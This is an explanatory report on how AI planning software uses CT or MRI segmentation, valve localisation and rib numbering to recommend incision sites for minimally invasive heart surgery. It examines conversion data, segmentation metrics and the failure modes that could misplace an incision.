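# Safety and Assurance of AI Incision Planning for Minimally Invasive Heart Surgery

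## What the software recommends and what a misplaced incision costs

Surgeons have traditionally reached the heart through a full median sternotomy, in which they saw through the whole length of the breastbone and spread the halves apart. Minimally invasive heart surgery is any heart operation through another opening, usually a much smaller one. *Establishing Minimally Invasive Cardiac Surgery in a Developing Country* (2024) takes that definition from New York State's reporting guidelines. *Planning minimally invasive mitral valve surgery* (Heuts, Maessen and Sardari Nia, 2018) reviews comparative studies in which patients with small incisions generally bled less, had fewer wound infections and went home sooner. They also spent longer on the heart-lung machine and had more strokes.

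Minimally invasive heart surgery gives the surgeon less room to work than opening the breastbone does. With the breastbone open, a valve that sits lower than expected is a minor problem. When the surgeon operates through a gap of a few centimetres between two ribs, the choice of gap largely determines what they can see and reach. A planning system is software that uses a preoperative CT or MRI scan to recommend where to make that opening, how long to make it, or both.

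### Routes to the heart

The heart lies between the lungs, behind the breastbone and a little to the left, resting on the diaphragm. Surgeons number the gaps between neighbouring ribs, called intercostal spaces, from the top down. They choose a space based on the target, the structure they have to reach.

The mitral valve separates the upper and lower chambers on the heart's left side and lies deep in the chest, towards the back. Surgeons usually reach it from the right, through a cut between the ribs called a right mini-thoracotomy, and open the left upper chamber (the left atrium) to see the valve. This main cut is the working port, and smaller holes nearby can admit a camera or a clamp. *Endo-Aortic Balloon Occlusion versus Transthoracic Clamping in Minimally Invasive Mitral Valve Surgery* (Kofler, Berretta and colleagues, 2025) covers 6,884 such operations from 2015 to 2021 in the Mini-Mitral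 International Registry. Surgeons entered through the front and side of the chest in 77% of them, and in the rest through the armpit or around the edge of the areola.

The aortic valve, at the heart's outlet, sits further forward, so many surgeons split only the upper part of the breastbone. This mini-sternotomy runs from the notch at the base of the neck to the third or fourth intercostal space and then turns sideways. According to *Minimally Invasive Aortic Valve Surgery* (2026), it suits more than 90% of candidates, and surgeons can extend it to a full sternotomy in under five minutes if problems arise. The alternative, a right anterior mini-thoracotomy, leaves the breastbone whole. *Mini-Sternotomy vs. Right Anterior Mini-Thoracotomy for Surgical Aortic Valve Replacement* (2025), a meta-analysis of ten studies and 30,524 patients, found no difference in deaths between the two. The thoracotomy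 took longer and led to more reoperations for bleeding, but fewer strokes.

Coronary arteries run over the heart's surface. In bypass surgery, the surgeon sews another vessel onto the artery beyond its blockage, most often the left internal thoracic artery, which runs down the inside of the chest wall. In the small-incision version, the surgeon must free the donor vessel and sew it on through the same opening, either a left mini-thoracotomy or a set of ports for robotic instruments. *Minimally invasive cardiac surgeries in 2022* (Shimokawa, Kumamaru and colleagues, 2025) reports 450 of these small-incision operations in Japan's national database for that year, 70% of them with a single graft.

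Valve surgery normally needs a still heart. A heart-lung machine drains blood from the large veins, adds oxygen and pumps it back into an artery, so the surgeon can stop the heart with an injected solution. Tubes would crowd a small incision, so surgeons usually connect the machine through the groin; in Kofler's registry, 95% of patients had the arterial tube in the femoral artery. The surgeon also has to shut off the aorta, with a clamp through the chest wall or a balloon inflated inside the vessel. Hospitals record the minutes on the machine as bypass time and the minutes with the aorta shut as cross-clamp time. Coronary surgeons often avoid both using the machine and shutting the aorta. In the Japanese series, they sewed 94% of the bypasses without the machine.

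### Choosing the incision without AI

The oldest method uses landmarks on the outside of the body. In *Survival Analysis of Minimally Invasive Mitral Valve Surgery Versus Conventional Median Sternotomy*, Saipia and Tungjitviboonkun (2025) place the cut for a right mini-thoracotomy in men 2–3 cm to the side of the nipple, centred on the line that drops from the front fold of the armpit. In women, the surgeon can hide the cut in the crease under the breast. These landmarks are quick to use and need no equipment, but they don't show the height of the valve, which can differ between two patients with the same nipple position.

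A CT scan supplies the missing depth. Heuts and colleagues use a three-dimensional reconstruction to decide, in order, whether the patient's arteries can take the machine's tubes and its reversed blood flow, how the surgeon should shut off the aorta, and which intercostal space is best. To choose the space, they compare the height of the right half of the diaphragm, which can bulge up into the line of approach, with the levels of the left atrium, the mitral valve and the groove where the surgeon will open the atrium. Ghannam, Rose and Umar Nasir (2025), in *Democratizing Minimally Invasive Mitral Repair*, instead measure the angle between a line across the ring of the mitral valve and a transverse line through the wall that divides the lower chambers, which helps them pick the space and the direction of approach. Their account is a surgical video, and its written summary gives no outcome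 figures. They name inconsistent incision planning as one reason more surgeons have not taken up the operation.

*Imaging and minimally invasive aortic valve replacement* (Loor and Roselli, 2015) describes a patient whose long ascending aorta had pushed the aortic valve far down the chest. The usual upper mini-sternotomy might have made the valve hard to reach, so the team planned to divide the lower part of the breastbone instead. Loor and Roselli conclude from such cases that the anatomy on the scan should determine the approach.

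Heuts and colleagues instead keep one standard technique and select the patients who suit it. By their criteria, about 30% of patients were less suitable, mostly because of calcified, winding or elongated arteries. A team that tailors the approach would use a planning system to decide where to cut, while a team that standardises would use it mainly to decide which patients to exclude, although Heuts and colleagues still choose the intercostal space for each patient.

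### What follows from a wrong choice

If the surgeon enters one intercostal space too low, the valve sits at an awkward angle and stitching takes longer. Exposure, which is how well the surgeon can see and reach the target, is worse. The surgeon may lengthen the cut or open a second intercostal space. If that fails, the surgeon abandons the small incision and opens the breastbone, which is called conversion. Loor and Roselli state that worse exposure makes the operation longer and conversion more likely. This is a plausible judgement from experienced surgeons, but they cite no measurement of how many minutes a misplaced incision adds.

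Operating through a small incision takes longer even when the incision is in the right place. *Minimally invasive or sternotomy approach in mitral valve surgery* (2021) compared matched patients and found that bypass averaged 146 minutes through a small incision and 111 minutes through a sternotomy. Deaths within 30 days did not differ significantly (1% against 3%). In *Endoscopic and direct vision approaches in minimally-invasive mitral and tricuspid valve surgery*, Doenst and colleagues (2025) made a similar comparison between two small-incision techniques in the Mini-Mitral registry. Median cross-clamp time was 65 minutes when surgeons looked directly through the incision and 90 when they worked entirely from a screen, but deaths in hospital were similar, at 1.4% and 1.3%. They note that longer clamping is associated with more deaths and kidney injury in other analyses, but caution that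 the association need not be causal. So the 25 extra minutes did no harm that the registry could detect, although the surgeons were expert and the patients somewhat selected. Extra time spent struggling with a badly placed port may have a different effect, which these studies did not isolate.

It is even harder to tell how often surgeons lengthen a cut or make a second one. These are probably the most common consequences of a slightly misplaced incision, but neither Kofler's nor Shimokawa's tables include them.

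They do count conversions. Kofler's two groups together had 118 conversions in 6,884 mitral operations, or 1.7%. In Japan in 2022, surgeons converted 0.6% of mitral repairs, 1.6% of aortic valve replacements and 1.6% of coronary bypasses. Conversion rates fall considerably as surgeons gain experience. *Minimally Invasive Coronary Artery Bypass Grafting for Predominantly Multivessel Coronary Artery Disease* (2026) cites a 306-patient series in which the rate fell from 5.2% to 1.3% between the earlier and later periods. For robot-assisted bypass, *Robotic Coronary Artery Bypass Grafting* (2026) cites a fall from 4.4% in one centre's first 500 cases to 1.6% in its next 500. If a hospital installed a planning system while its surgeons were still learning, conversions would drop even if the system had no effect.

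All these rates also leave out the patients whom surgeons sent straight to sternotomy after looking at the scan.

The causes of conversion matter more here than the totals, because a better incision site can prevent only some conversions. Bleeding was the most common named cause in Kofler's registry (35 cases). It also caused five of the eleven conversions in *Sternum-sparing multivessel coronary surgery as a routine procedure* (2024) and five of the nine in the robotic series *Small cuts, big questions* (2025). *Building a successful minimally invasive mitral valve repair program* (2023) reports that all three conversions at Massachusetts General Hospital followed bleeding or a tear in the wall of the aorta. The conversions in *Transthoracic Cross-Clamping Versus Endo-Aortic Balloon Occlusion in Minimally Invasive Mitral Valve Surgery* (2026) happened because a guidewire would not pass,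 the heart would not stop, or the heart's rhythm collapsed afterwards. *Anteroposterior Diameter Is Associated with Conversion from Right Minithoracotomy to Median Sternotomy* (2025), a study of whether chest shape on CT predicts trouble, attributes two of its four conversions to a valve that still leaked after repair.

| Series | Operation | Conversions | Put down to poor exposure or restricted access |
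|---|---|---|---|
| Kofler and colleagues | Mitral | 118 | 12 |
| *Sternum-sparing multivessel coronary surgery as a routine procedure* | Coronary | 11 | 0 |
| *Small cuts, big questions* | Robotic mitral and coronary | 9 | 1 |
| *Transthoracic Cross-Clamping Versus Endo-Aortic Balloon Occlusion in Minimally Invasive Mitral Valve Surgery* | Mitral | 8 | 0 |
| *Anteroposterior Diameter Is Associated with Conversion from Right Minithoracotomy to Median Sternotomy* | Right mini-thoracotomy | 4 | 1 |
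| *Building a successful minimally invasive mitral valve repair program* | Mitral repair | 3 | 0 |

That makes 14 of 153, about 9%. The true share could be higher, because Kofler's table gives no cause for 11 of the 118, and a surgeon who can barely see is presumably more likely to tear something or leave a valve leaking, which the records would then list under bleeding or failed repair. It could be lower, because poor exposure has causes other than the wrong intercostal space. Aortic valve surgery may differ. Loor and Roselli cite an analysis of 1,193 intended small-incision operations at their own hospital, where surgeons converted 2.8%, mostly because of the heart's position or other unusual anatomy. They add that routine CT has almost eliminated conversions there, but give no before-and-after figures.

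Twelve exposure-related conversions occurred in 6,884 mitral operations, a rate of fewer than two per thousand. A study of ordinary size would see too few of these conversions to show whether a planning system works.

Outcomes after conversion depend heavily on why the surgeon converted. *Decision Making during the Learning Curve of Minimally Invasive Mitral Valve Surgery* (2022) distinguishes intended conversion, where the surgeon finds the anatomy inaccessible, from emergency conversion after damage to the heart or a great vessel. A badly placed incision should mostly lead to the intended kind. The three converted patients at Massachusetts General went home without further complications. In *Lessons learned from robotic assisted coronary artery bypass*, no converted patient died, though two had heart attacks after the operation. One of the four converted patients in the chest-shape study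 had a stroke, compared with two of about 250 others. Older results were worse. Of 34 patients converted during mitral surgery, most of them for bleeding, lung adhesions or aortic tears, nearly a quarter died within 30 days. Series this small cannot give a reliable estimate of risk, and published coronary series often mix planned with emergency conversions. *Robotic Coronary Artery Bypass Grafting* lists the link between conversion and later harm as a research gap.

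### From scan to cut

A planning system starts with a stack of CT or MRI slices. It first segments the scan, labelling each small volume element as rib, breastbone, heart chamber and so on. Next it locates the target. For a valve, it fits a flat surface, the valve plane, to the valve's ring, and the perpendicular to that plane gives the ideal line of sight. The software extends this line outwards to the chest wall and selects the intercostal space there, or the nearest usable one. It may also calculate how long the cut should be from the depth of the target, the angle of approach and the width of the gap. The surgeon accepts or changes the result. Before the surgeon cuts, someone has to transfer the chosen point from the scan to the skin of a patient who now lies in a different position, perhaps with one lung deflated.

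Machine learning typically does the segmentation, and sometimes picks out the landmarks that define the valve. Fitting a plane, extending a line and measuring a distance are plain geometry, not learned from data. A product or paper can therefore be labelled "AI" when its only learned part is the one that marks out the ribs and the heart. Automating segmentation saves time. Mank, Thabit and colleagues (2025), in *State-of-the-art artificial intelligence methods for pre-operative planning...*, a review of heart and chest surgery, found automated methods that segmented the aorta or its valve in 12 seconds to 7 minutes, against 30 to 60 minutes by hand. But accurate segmentation does not guarantee a good incision, because the rule that turns anatomy into a cut comes from its designers' idea of a good approach, and it can be wrong on a perfectly labelled scan.

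### Displaying anatomy and recommending an incision

Most software that surgeons now use does not apply that rule. Heuts and colleagues, and Loor and Roselli, describe three-dimensional software that shows the ribs, vessels and valve. One program in the Heuts workflow also simulates passing a tube through the groin arteries to help choose the tube's size and which side to insert it on, but the surgeon still chooses the intercostal space.

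A surgeon who rotates a model on a screen may notice that a rib is missing or that the valve is in an odd place. If the software outputs only "fourth intercostal space", the surgeon cannot see the fault, and the recommendation looks as reasonable as any other.

Most published AI work helps surgeons see and measure the anatomy and does not recommend where to cut. Mank and colleagues searched the literature up to August 2024 and included 32 studies, whose main uses were segmentation, tumour detection, prosthesis sizing and automated measurement. Of the 16 aortic studies, 13 concerned valves that doctors deliver by catheter, usually through an artery in the groin, which leaves no chest incision to plan. *Artificial Intelligence in Adult Cardiovascular Medicine and Surgery* (Magouliotis, Sicouri and colleagues, 2026), whose search ran to October 2025, likewise describes surgical planning as faster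 segmentation that feeds printed models and virtual reality. In one lung surgery series it cites, surgeons changed their plan in 4 of 10 cases after viewing the reconstruction. A few research prototypes also propose an incision site, including one in a deep-learning study from Rennes.

It remains unconfirmed whether any regulator has cleared a product that recommends an incision site or size for heart surgery. Neither review lists such a product among the main planning uses, but both teams searched for papers rather than checking regulators' device registers, and a manufacturer can sell a cleared product that no journal article describes. A hospital offered "AI incision planning" should therefore ask what the regulator cleared, since clearance to display and measure anatomy would not show that anyone had tested the advice on where to cut.

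## Turning a CT or MRI scan into a labelled three-dimensional model

The software can only measure what the scanner recorded. Hospitals usually scan the heart to examine its arteries or valves, and a scan that works well for that purpose can leave out the upper ribs or the skin, which are also needed to plan an incision.

### Settings on the scanner

Wang, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *Innovative Integration of 4D Cardiovascular Reconstruction and Hologram*, describe the settings of a heart CT protocol in detail. They scanned 21 patients awaiting heart surgery, 14 of them for coronary bypass, and built moving models that surgeons viewed as holograms. An incision-planning system would need nearly the same data, although these models did not recommend an incision.

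Blood and heart muscle absorb X-rays almost equally, so on a plain CT the inside of a chamber barely differs from its wall. The team injected 70 ml of an iodine-based contrast agent into an arm vein to make the blood appear bright, and timed the scan to the agent's arrival. If the scan starts too early or too late, the left atrium looks faint and the software can't locate its wall reliably. The ribs are visible with or without contrast.

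The heart moves during the scan, which blurs the image. To reduce the blur, the scanner records the heart's electrical signal and groups the X-ray data from the same moment of successive beats, a technique called gating. Wang and colleagues reconstructed 11 such moments and took the ribs, breastbone and diaphragm from the one 70% of the way through the beat, when the heart is relaxed. The ring of the mitral valve shifts and changes shape during each beat, so two moments from the same scan can give two different valve planes. Imaging the whole beat also exposes the patient to more radiation, and the average dose in Wang's study was about 15 millisieverts.

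Their slices were 0.625 mm thick. A CT image consists of voxels, small blocks that each hold one brightness value. A voxel that straddles bone and muscle holds an average of the two, and thicker slices contain more of these mixed voxels. *Hybrid Context Forests and Bilateral Viterbi Matching for 3D Rib Centerline Tracing* (Quan Wang, 2026) explains that this averaging can create false bridges between neighbouring ribs, as can calcium in the rib cartilage. Thin slices may matter less for ribs than for valves. In *A deep learning-based approach to automated rib fracture detection and CWIS classification*, Marting, Borren and colleagues (2025) found no significant difference in fracture detection between scans with slices below 2 mm and scans with thicker ones. A valve's ring is much thinner than a rib and probably needs the finer slices.

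The patients held their breath after breathing out. Breathing in lowers the diaphragm and heart and raises the ribs, so the same valve can lie opposite a lower intercostal space when the lungs are full. If a patient breathes during the scan, the image can contain a step that makes a rib look broken or doubled.

Wang and colleagues do not report the position of the patients' arms during the scan. Radiographers usually ask patients to raise their arms, because arm bones beside the chest cause streaks in the image. Raised arms pull the skin of the chest upwards, so the nipple can lie over a different rib than it does in the operating theatre. This should distort the model's skin more than its ribs or heart.

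The model can include the patient's skin only if the image is wide enough to reach it. A CT slice is often a grid of 512 by 512 pixels. With pixels of 0.23 mm, the size Wang and colleagues used, such a grid would span only 118 mm, which is enough for the heart but not for the chest. With 0.8 mm pixels, it spans 410 mm and reaches the skin of most patients. A radiographer can reconstruct both versions from one scan if someone requests them before the hospital deletes the raw data.

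The scan's vertical coverage is harder to fix afterwards. Wang and colleagues scanned 157.5 mm, from just above the point where the windpipe divides to below the diaphragm. Neighbouring ribs sit about 22 mm apart, so this range covers roughly seven of the twelve rib levels and probably misses most of the first rib. Software that numbers the ribs from the top would then have no starting point.

### CT and MRI

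Bone absorbs X-rays strongly, so ribs are among the easiest structures to find on CT. MRI detects signals from hydrogen, mostly in water and fat. The hard outer layer of a rib and the air in the lung behind it both give almost no signal, so the edge between them is faint.

| Structure | CT with contrast | Heart MRI |
|---|---|---|
| Ribs | Bright, with sharp edges | Dark and hard to separate from the lung |
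| Skin | Clear if the image is wide enough | Visible if the image is wide enough, often in thick slices |
| Heart chambers | Clear while contrast fills them | Clear without contrast |
| Valves | Fine detail of the ring and any calcium | Good view of movement, but thick slices can miss the ring |

MRI also spares the patient radiation. Its usual film of the heart, the short-axis cine, is a stack of slices across the two ventricles, with one end at the valves. Each slice is often about 8 mm thick. Hadler, Ammann and colleagues (2026), in *A comparison of vendor artificial intelligence solutions for automated post-processing*, ran three programs, two of them commercial, on films from 346 cases. At the valve end, two programs marked the right ventricle in slices where experts had not, with false-positive rates of 24% and 14%. The third missed it in 32% of the slices where experts had marked it.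 A system that located the valve plane from such a stack would rely on these slices.

Other kinds of MRI cover the chest wall, and software can label some of the structures they show. *In search of truth* (Giebeler, Krishnaswamy and colleagues, 2026) reports that TotalSegmentator, an open-source program, can label up to 85 structures throughout the body on MRI and up to 238 on CT.

No published incision planner is confirmed to use MRI. The workflow of Heuts and colleagues starts from CT, as does the planning tool in *Minimal invasive aortic valve replacement*, which segments the rib cage automatically and lets the user pick an incision site on it. The review *Cardiac Computed Tomography* also describes using CT to choose where to open the chest for mitral surgery. Infobae reported in September 2026 that Children's Hospital of Philadelphia builds heart models from CT, MRI and three-dimensional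 ultrasound, but the article does not mention ribs or incisions. A team with only a standard heart MRI would probably need a second scan for the ribs, and aligning the two scans would add further error.

### How a segmentation network learns

Most current segmentation programs use some form of U-Net, a neural network with two halves. The first half shrinks the image step by step, so the network can use information from a wide area at once. The second half enlarges it again and assigns a label to each voxel, using fine detail carried over from the first half.

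Developers train the network on scans that experts have already labelled. The network predicts the labels, a formula called the loss turns its mistakes into a single number, and the training program adjusts the network's internal weights to reduce that number. This process repeats thousands of times. Ko, Le and colleagues (2026), in *Dual sagittal-guided coarse-to-fine rib segmentation and numbering in chest CT*, used a loss with two equal parts. One part penalises each wrong pixel, more heavily when the network was confident. The other is one minus the overlap ratio, which is the area shared by the prediction and the label divided by their combined area. On their validation images, the overlap ratio was 93.1% when they trained with both parts and 89.1% with the pixel part alone.

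Developers must also choose how much of the scan the network processes at once and how many levels the network has. nnU-Net, an open-source framework, makes these choices automatically from the properties of the training scans. Marting and colleagues used it with default settings to build a network that numbers ribs. They ran TotalSegmentator on 106 scans, corrected its mistakes by hand and trained the network on the corrected labels. This saves a great deal of labelling, but the new network trains on any mistakes the reviewer misses.

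TotalSegmentator is an nnU-Net trained on 1,204 CT scans from University Hospital Basel. *Rule-based outlier detection of AI-generated anatomy segmentations* (2024) traces its rib labels to a dataset in which all the ribs formed a single mask, which left out the part of each rib nearest the spine. TotalSegmentator's developers split this mask into 24 ribs by post-processing.

Of the six open-source models that Giebeler and colleagues compared, five used TotalSegmentator's training data. Four of those five made visible rib errors in the same patient, though the errors differed. The fifth used a refined version of the labels and agreed better with the sixth model, which was trained on separate data. Agreement between two models is therefore weak evidence that either is right, unless their training labels came from different sources.

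A narrow task can need far fewer scans. Matthew Jolley, a cardiologist at the Philadelphia hospital, told Infobae that his team starts using an AI model after training it on 10 to 20 pairs of images and finished heart models. He said the results match a trained professional's work, but the article gives no measurements to support this.

### Overlap and surface distance

Researchers usually score a segmentation by how well it overlaps the reference standard, typically an expert's labels. If A is the set of voxels the expert marked and B is the set the software marked, then

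Dice = 2|A∩B| / (|A| + |B|)

where |A| is the size of A, and A∩B contains the voxels that both marked.

Suppose a heart is a cube 100 mm on each side, with a volume of 1,000,000 mm³. The software labels the whole cube correctly but adds a false spike 10 mm by 10 mm across and 20 mm long. The overlap is 1,000,000 mm³ and the software's labelled volume, B, is 1,002,000 mm³, so the Dice score is 2,000,000 / 2,002,000, or 0.999.

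Suppose instead that there is no spike, but the software draws the cube 1 mm too large on every side. B grows to 1,061,208 mm³ and the score drops to 0.970, which is worse than the score with the spike. Yet this error would hardly change an incision plan, while a spike on the edge of the mitral valve could tilt the valve plane badly, because some of the points that define the plane would lie up to 2 cm from the true ring.

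Surface distance measures the error at the boundary instead. For each point on the software's surface, the program finds the nearest point on the expert's surface and records the gap. It can also measure in the other direction, from the expert's surface to the software's. Researchers report the average gap, the largest gap (the Hausdorff distance), or the 95th percentile (HD95), which ignores the worst 5% of points so that one stray voxel doesn't dominate the result. For the two errors on the cube, measured from the software's surface:

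| Error | Dice | Average gap | HD95 | Largest gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 mm too large everywhere | 0.970 | 1.0 mm | 1.0 mm | 1.7 mm |
| One 20 mm spike | 0.999 | 0.2 mm | 0 mm | 20 mm |

The spike covers only about 1.5% of the surface, so HD95 does not reflect it either. For a planning system, the useful figure is the largest gap around the valve and along the ribs that border the chosen space.

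The direction of measurement also matters. Quan Wang's program traces a line along the centre of each rib. On 12 test scans, its lines were about 2 mm from the expert's on average, but HD95 exceeded 10 mm for 25 of the 286 ribs. The worst case was 66 mm, because the program had traced only about a third of the rib. Every point on that short line was close to the true rib, so the distances from the program's line to the expert's were small even though most of the rib was missing. All 286 ribs would have passed Wang's 10 mm test if he had measured only in that direction, but eight failed when he measured in both.

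### From outlines to measurements

A planning system calculates distances and angles from the outlines, and these measurements can be wrong even when the outlines score well. A 2026 heart MRI study, released as a preprint, gives an example. Xu, Jiang and colleagues trained an open-source program, CorSeg-CineSAX, on scans from 2,382 people at 12 centres. Yesil Science's *Open source AI segments complex cardiac MRIs* (2026), a news summary of the preprint, reports that they tested it on 1,505 people who between them had 16 heart diseases, 11 of which were absent from the training data.

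The program's Dice score for the cavity of the left ventricle was 0.923, compared with 0.894 for human observers. It was slightly worse than humans on the muscle wall (0.847 against 0.875). Its volumes agreed closely with the reference, but doctors often need the ejection fraction, the share of its blood that the ventricle pumps out with each beat. The program's agreement on ejection fraction was 0.855 and the humans' was 0.969, on a scale where 1 is perfect.

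The ejection fraction is calculated from two volumes, so errors in both can add up. If a ventricle holds 150 ml when full and 60 ml after it contracts, the ejection fraction is 60%. If the software measures the full volume 5% too low and the contracted volume 5% too high, the result is 56%. If both measurements were 5% too low, the errors would cancel out. Yesil Science blames small mistakes at the tip of the heart, where the program's Dice score was lowest, but cites no experiment that isolates this cause. The agreement score also depends on how much patients differ, so 0.855 and 0.969 are comparable only if they come from similar groups, which the summary does not establish.

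A valve's tilt and its depth below the skin are also calculated measurements, and they depend on a ring that makes up a tiny share of the heart's voxels. The gap for incision angles may be larger or smaller than the gap for ejection fraction, because the calculations differ. Even so, a high Dice score for the whole heart is poor evidence that the valve plane is right, and the same caution applies to the Rennes prototype's segmentation scores.

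### Where segmentation breaks down

Poor images cause some failures. In Marting's study, streaks in the CT scans of two patients led the software to assign four fractures to the wrong rib. Heart patients often have metal in the chest, such as a pacemaker or wires from an earlier sternotomy, which can cause similar streaks.

Failures occur even under good conditions. *Cardiac magnetic resonance imaging in the German National Cohort (NAKO)* (Full, Schirrmeister and colleagues, 2026) applied an nnU-Net-based model to heart MRI films from 29,908 participants in a population study. After quality control, 95.0% could be included, counting results of middling quality. The project, which had set up its own quality checks, excluded the other 1,500 or so people, but a hospital planning an operation cannot exclude the patient.

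Unusual anatomy can make a network fail almost completely. Research in the European Society of Radiology's *Research Presentation Session* tested TotalSegmentator's MRI version on polycystic kidneys, which cysts enlarge and deform. The average Dice score was 0.32, with individual results from 0.03 to 0.90. Another program, which needed a person to draw a rough box around each kidney, scored 0.78. In heart patients, a sunken breastbone or a greatly enlarged left atrium could pose the same kind of problem. However, CorSeg-CineSAX worked on 11 diseases that were not in its training data, so a new diagnosis does not necessarily mean a shape that the network can't handle. Ko and colleagues report consistent results in patients with fractures or a curved spine, but they had only three such patients.

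A change of scanner or hospital seems to cause smaller losses on average. CorSeg-CineSAX scored 0.908 on data from its own centres and 0.883 on external data. Marting's software numbered 94% of detected fractures correctly in its internal test and 95% at a hospital that had supplied no training scans. This second test was fairly easy because its 28 scans came from another Dutch hospital in a trial whose other hospitals had supplied training data.

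When a program's accuracy drops at a new hospital, part of the drop may occur because developers tuned the program on its original test scans, which inflated the first score. Quan Wang's program labelled 97.2% of ribs correctly on his 12 test scans, but he had adjusted about 60 numerical settings while looking at results from those same scans. When he retrained the networks and tested them on held-out scans from the whole collection, accuracy was 91.8%. All the scans came from one source, so the drop of more than five percentage points was not due to a change of hospital.

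A mismatch in file formats can cause larger errors than a change of scanner. CT brightness has a standard scale on which air is about −1,000, but some of Wang's files stored air as about 0. If software applies the wrong scale, its threshold for bone is off by roughly a thousand units, and it can label soft tissue as bone. Wang's program checks the darkest value in each file and corrects the scale if necessary.

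There is much less evidence on whether segmentation works equally well for men and women, for different ethnic groups or for people of different sizes. Wang's rib collection lacked the information needed to compare subgroups. In the comparison by Giebeler and colleagues, the patient whose ribs they show as an example of failure was the only woman among four people. That sample is too small to establish or rule out a difference between the sexes.

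An average Dice score can easily hide differences between patient groups. If a group makes up 5% of the test patients and its Dice scores are 0.20 lower than everyone else's, the overall average drops by only 0.01.

### Numbering the ribs

Software can outline every rib correctly but number them wrongly. If it misses the first rib and labels the second as number one, every number below is off by one, and the space it labels as the fourth is really the fifth. In Wang's scans, one space was about 22 mm. The Dice score for the whole rib cage stays high because misnumbering the ribs doesn't change their outlines. If researchers instead compare each numbered rib with its true counterpart, the overlap for the misnumbered ribs falls to zero.

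This error can reach the patient if the planning system gives the incision site only as a number. If the system prints "fourth intercostal space", the surgeon counts down the patient's real ribs, usually from the ridge where the second rib meets the breastbone, and enters one space higher than planned. A spot marked on the three-dimensional model is in the right place even if the neighbouring ribs are misnumbered, so a planning system should show the site on the model as well as its number.

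The simplest numbering method sorts the ribs on each side from top to bottom and counts them. Ko and colleagues do this, and it works as long as the segmentation contains every rib. But the first rib, which is short and lies close to the collarbone, is the hardest to segment. Ko and colleagues' average Dice score was 79% for the first rib, compared with 97% for the seventh.

Quan Wang's program compares each traced line with the average position and shape of every rib, then chooses the set of rib numbers with the lowest total mismatch. It penalises skipped numbers and favours solutions in which left and right agree. With the same U-Net supplying the traces, the full procedure raised accuracy from 83.6% to 92.0% on the 12 test scans. But the program measures height from the top of the lungs. In the two worst scans of the larger test, the image had cut off the top of the chest or the program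 had mistaken a piece of collarbone for a rib, and the numbers shifted by one. A heart CT that starts just above the division of the windpipe could cause the same mistake. The low-dose overview picture that radiographers take before the main scan could show the missing ribs if the software used it.

Measured error rates vary with the patients and what researchers count as an error. The largest collection is *CTSpinoPelvic1K* (Schwing, Schehr and colleagues, 2026), which combined two automatic programs to label ribs on 802 abdominal CT scans and then looked for contradictions. These scans show only the lowest ribs, so the results are more relevant to the numbering software than to the rib spaces that heart surgeons use.

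| Study | Scans | Software | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marting and colleagues | 30 trauma | TotalSegmentator | 92.5% of ribs correct; at least one error in 11 patients |
| Marting and colleagues | 30 trauma | Their own nnU-Net | 95.5% of ribs correct; at least one error in 7 patients |
| Ko and colleagues | 50 chest | Six methods | Every rib correct in 43 to 50 scans |
| Quan Wang | 59 chest | His own program | 91.8% of ribs correct, counting incomplete traces as errors |
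| Schwing and colleagues | 802 abdominal | Two programs combined | Two numbers on one rib in 151 scans; ribs out of step with the spine in 24 |

The number of patients with errors is more informative than the percentage of ribs with errors. TotalSegmentator's 7.5% error rate in Marting's study amounts to about 54 wrong ribs, concentrated in 11 of the 30 patients. These were trauma patients, and the error rate would probably be lower in heart patients with intact ribs. Ko's own method was correct on all 50 scans, but a sample of that size is still compatible with a true failure rate of up to about 6%.

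The third to sixth ribs matter most here because they border the third, fourth and fifth spaces. Giebeler and colleagues studied these ribs on 18 sets of images from their four patients. They excluded the first two pairs because some scans, made to screen for lung cancer, showed only part of them. They had no expert labels, so they compared each model's labels with the voxels that all six models had marked. Dice scores ranged from 65% to 95%. An earlier preprint of the same study, *In search of truth* (2025), describes one case in which the label for the left sixth rib included part of the seventh. Software that used these labels to measure the gap below the sixth rib would give a meaningless result.

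Some people do not have twelve pairs of ribs. *Med-Query* (2022) cites an estimate that 5–8% of people may have eleven, and two of Marting's 30 patients did. Schwing and colleagues found 16 ribs attached to vertebrae of the lower back, which normally have none, and labelled another 98 as stunted twelfth ribs. Software can also label a rib where none exists. *Automated Thoracolumbar Stump Rib Detection and Analysis in a Large CT Cohort* (2025) found noticeable segmentation errors in 1.8% of 2,464 ribs, including one where the model labelled a bony projection of a lower-back vertebra as a rib.

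All these variants are at the bottom of the rib cage. They should not affect a count from the top, so a missing twelfth rib would not change which space is counted as the fourth, but a network that has learned to label twelve pairs may stretch or shift its labels to fit. Marting and colleagues found that TotalSegmentator made errors in patients with eleven pairs, and their own network misnumbered a fracture in one such patient. An extra rib above the first, attached to the lowest neck vertebra, would be more dangerous for heart surgery because it would push the whole count down by one.

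A network also needs a label for each structure it finds. Schwing and colleagues point out that if a labelling scheme stops at rib 12, the person preparing the training data must either give an extra rib a false number or leave it out. They cite a study of vertebra labelling in which earlier methods numbered the whole spine correctly in 77% of people, while a version designed to recognise extra and missing vertebrae did so in 99%.

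They also describe a useful automatic check, which compares each rib's number with that of the vertebra it joins. After correction, only 2 of 5,753 ribs did not match. The labels are therefore consistent, but some could still be wrong, because the team had used the same rule to renumber some of the ribs. The check requires the segmented ribs to reach the spine, and TotalSegmentator's do not. It also requires correctly numbered vertebrae, which a heart scan may not provide because it leaves out the neck, where the count begins. Whoever reviews the labels before the operation then has to find another fixed point to count from.

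## Locating the valve and choosing the incision site

After labelling the ribs and the heart, the software has to locate the target and choose an intercostal space that leads to it. Published planning systems generally make this choice using a rule written by their designers, rather than one learned from which incisions worked well in past operations. Most published tests check the systems' measurements but not this rule.

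### The nearest intercostal space

The simplest rule is to enter through the intercostal space closest to the target. For the aortic valve, planners usually measure to the sinotubular junction, the point just above the valve where the bulging base of the aorta narrows into a tube. *Automated CTA based measurements for planning support of minimally invasive aortic valve* (2017) presents an algorithm that finds this junction and the intercostal spaces on a CT scan, then picks the nearest space. The paper reports that the algorithm detected the spaces accurately in all 20 patients tested. The fourth space was the closest in 12 of them, so always entering through the fourth would have missed the closest space in the other eight.

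The developers also compared the algorithm's position for the junction with one marked by hand. The median distance between the two was 1.4 mm, and the middle half of these distances ran from 0.91 to 4.7 mm. Two human observers differed by a median of 1.0 mm, and the middle half of their differences ran from 0.54 to 1.3 mm.

The upper ends of those ranges matter more than the medians, because large errors are the ones that harm patients and a median does not show how large they are. In a typical patient, the algorithm was only 0.4 mm worse than a second person, which would hardly ever change an incision. But in about five of the 20 patients it was off by 4.7 mm or more, whereas the largest quarter of the differences between two people began at 1.3 mm.

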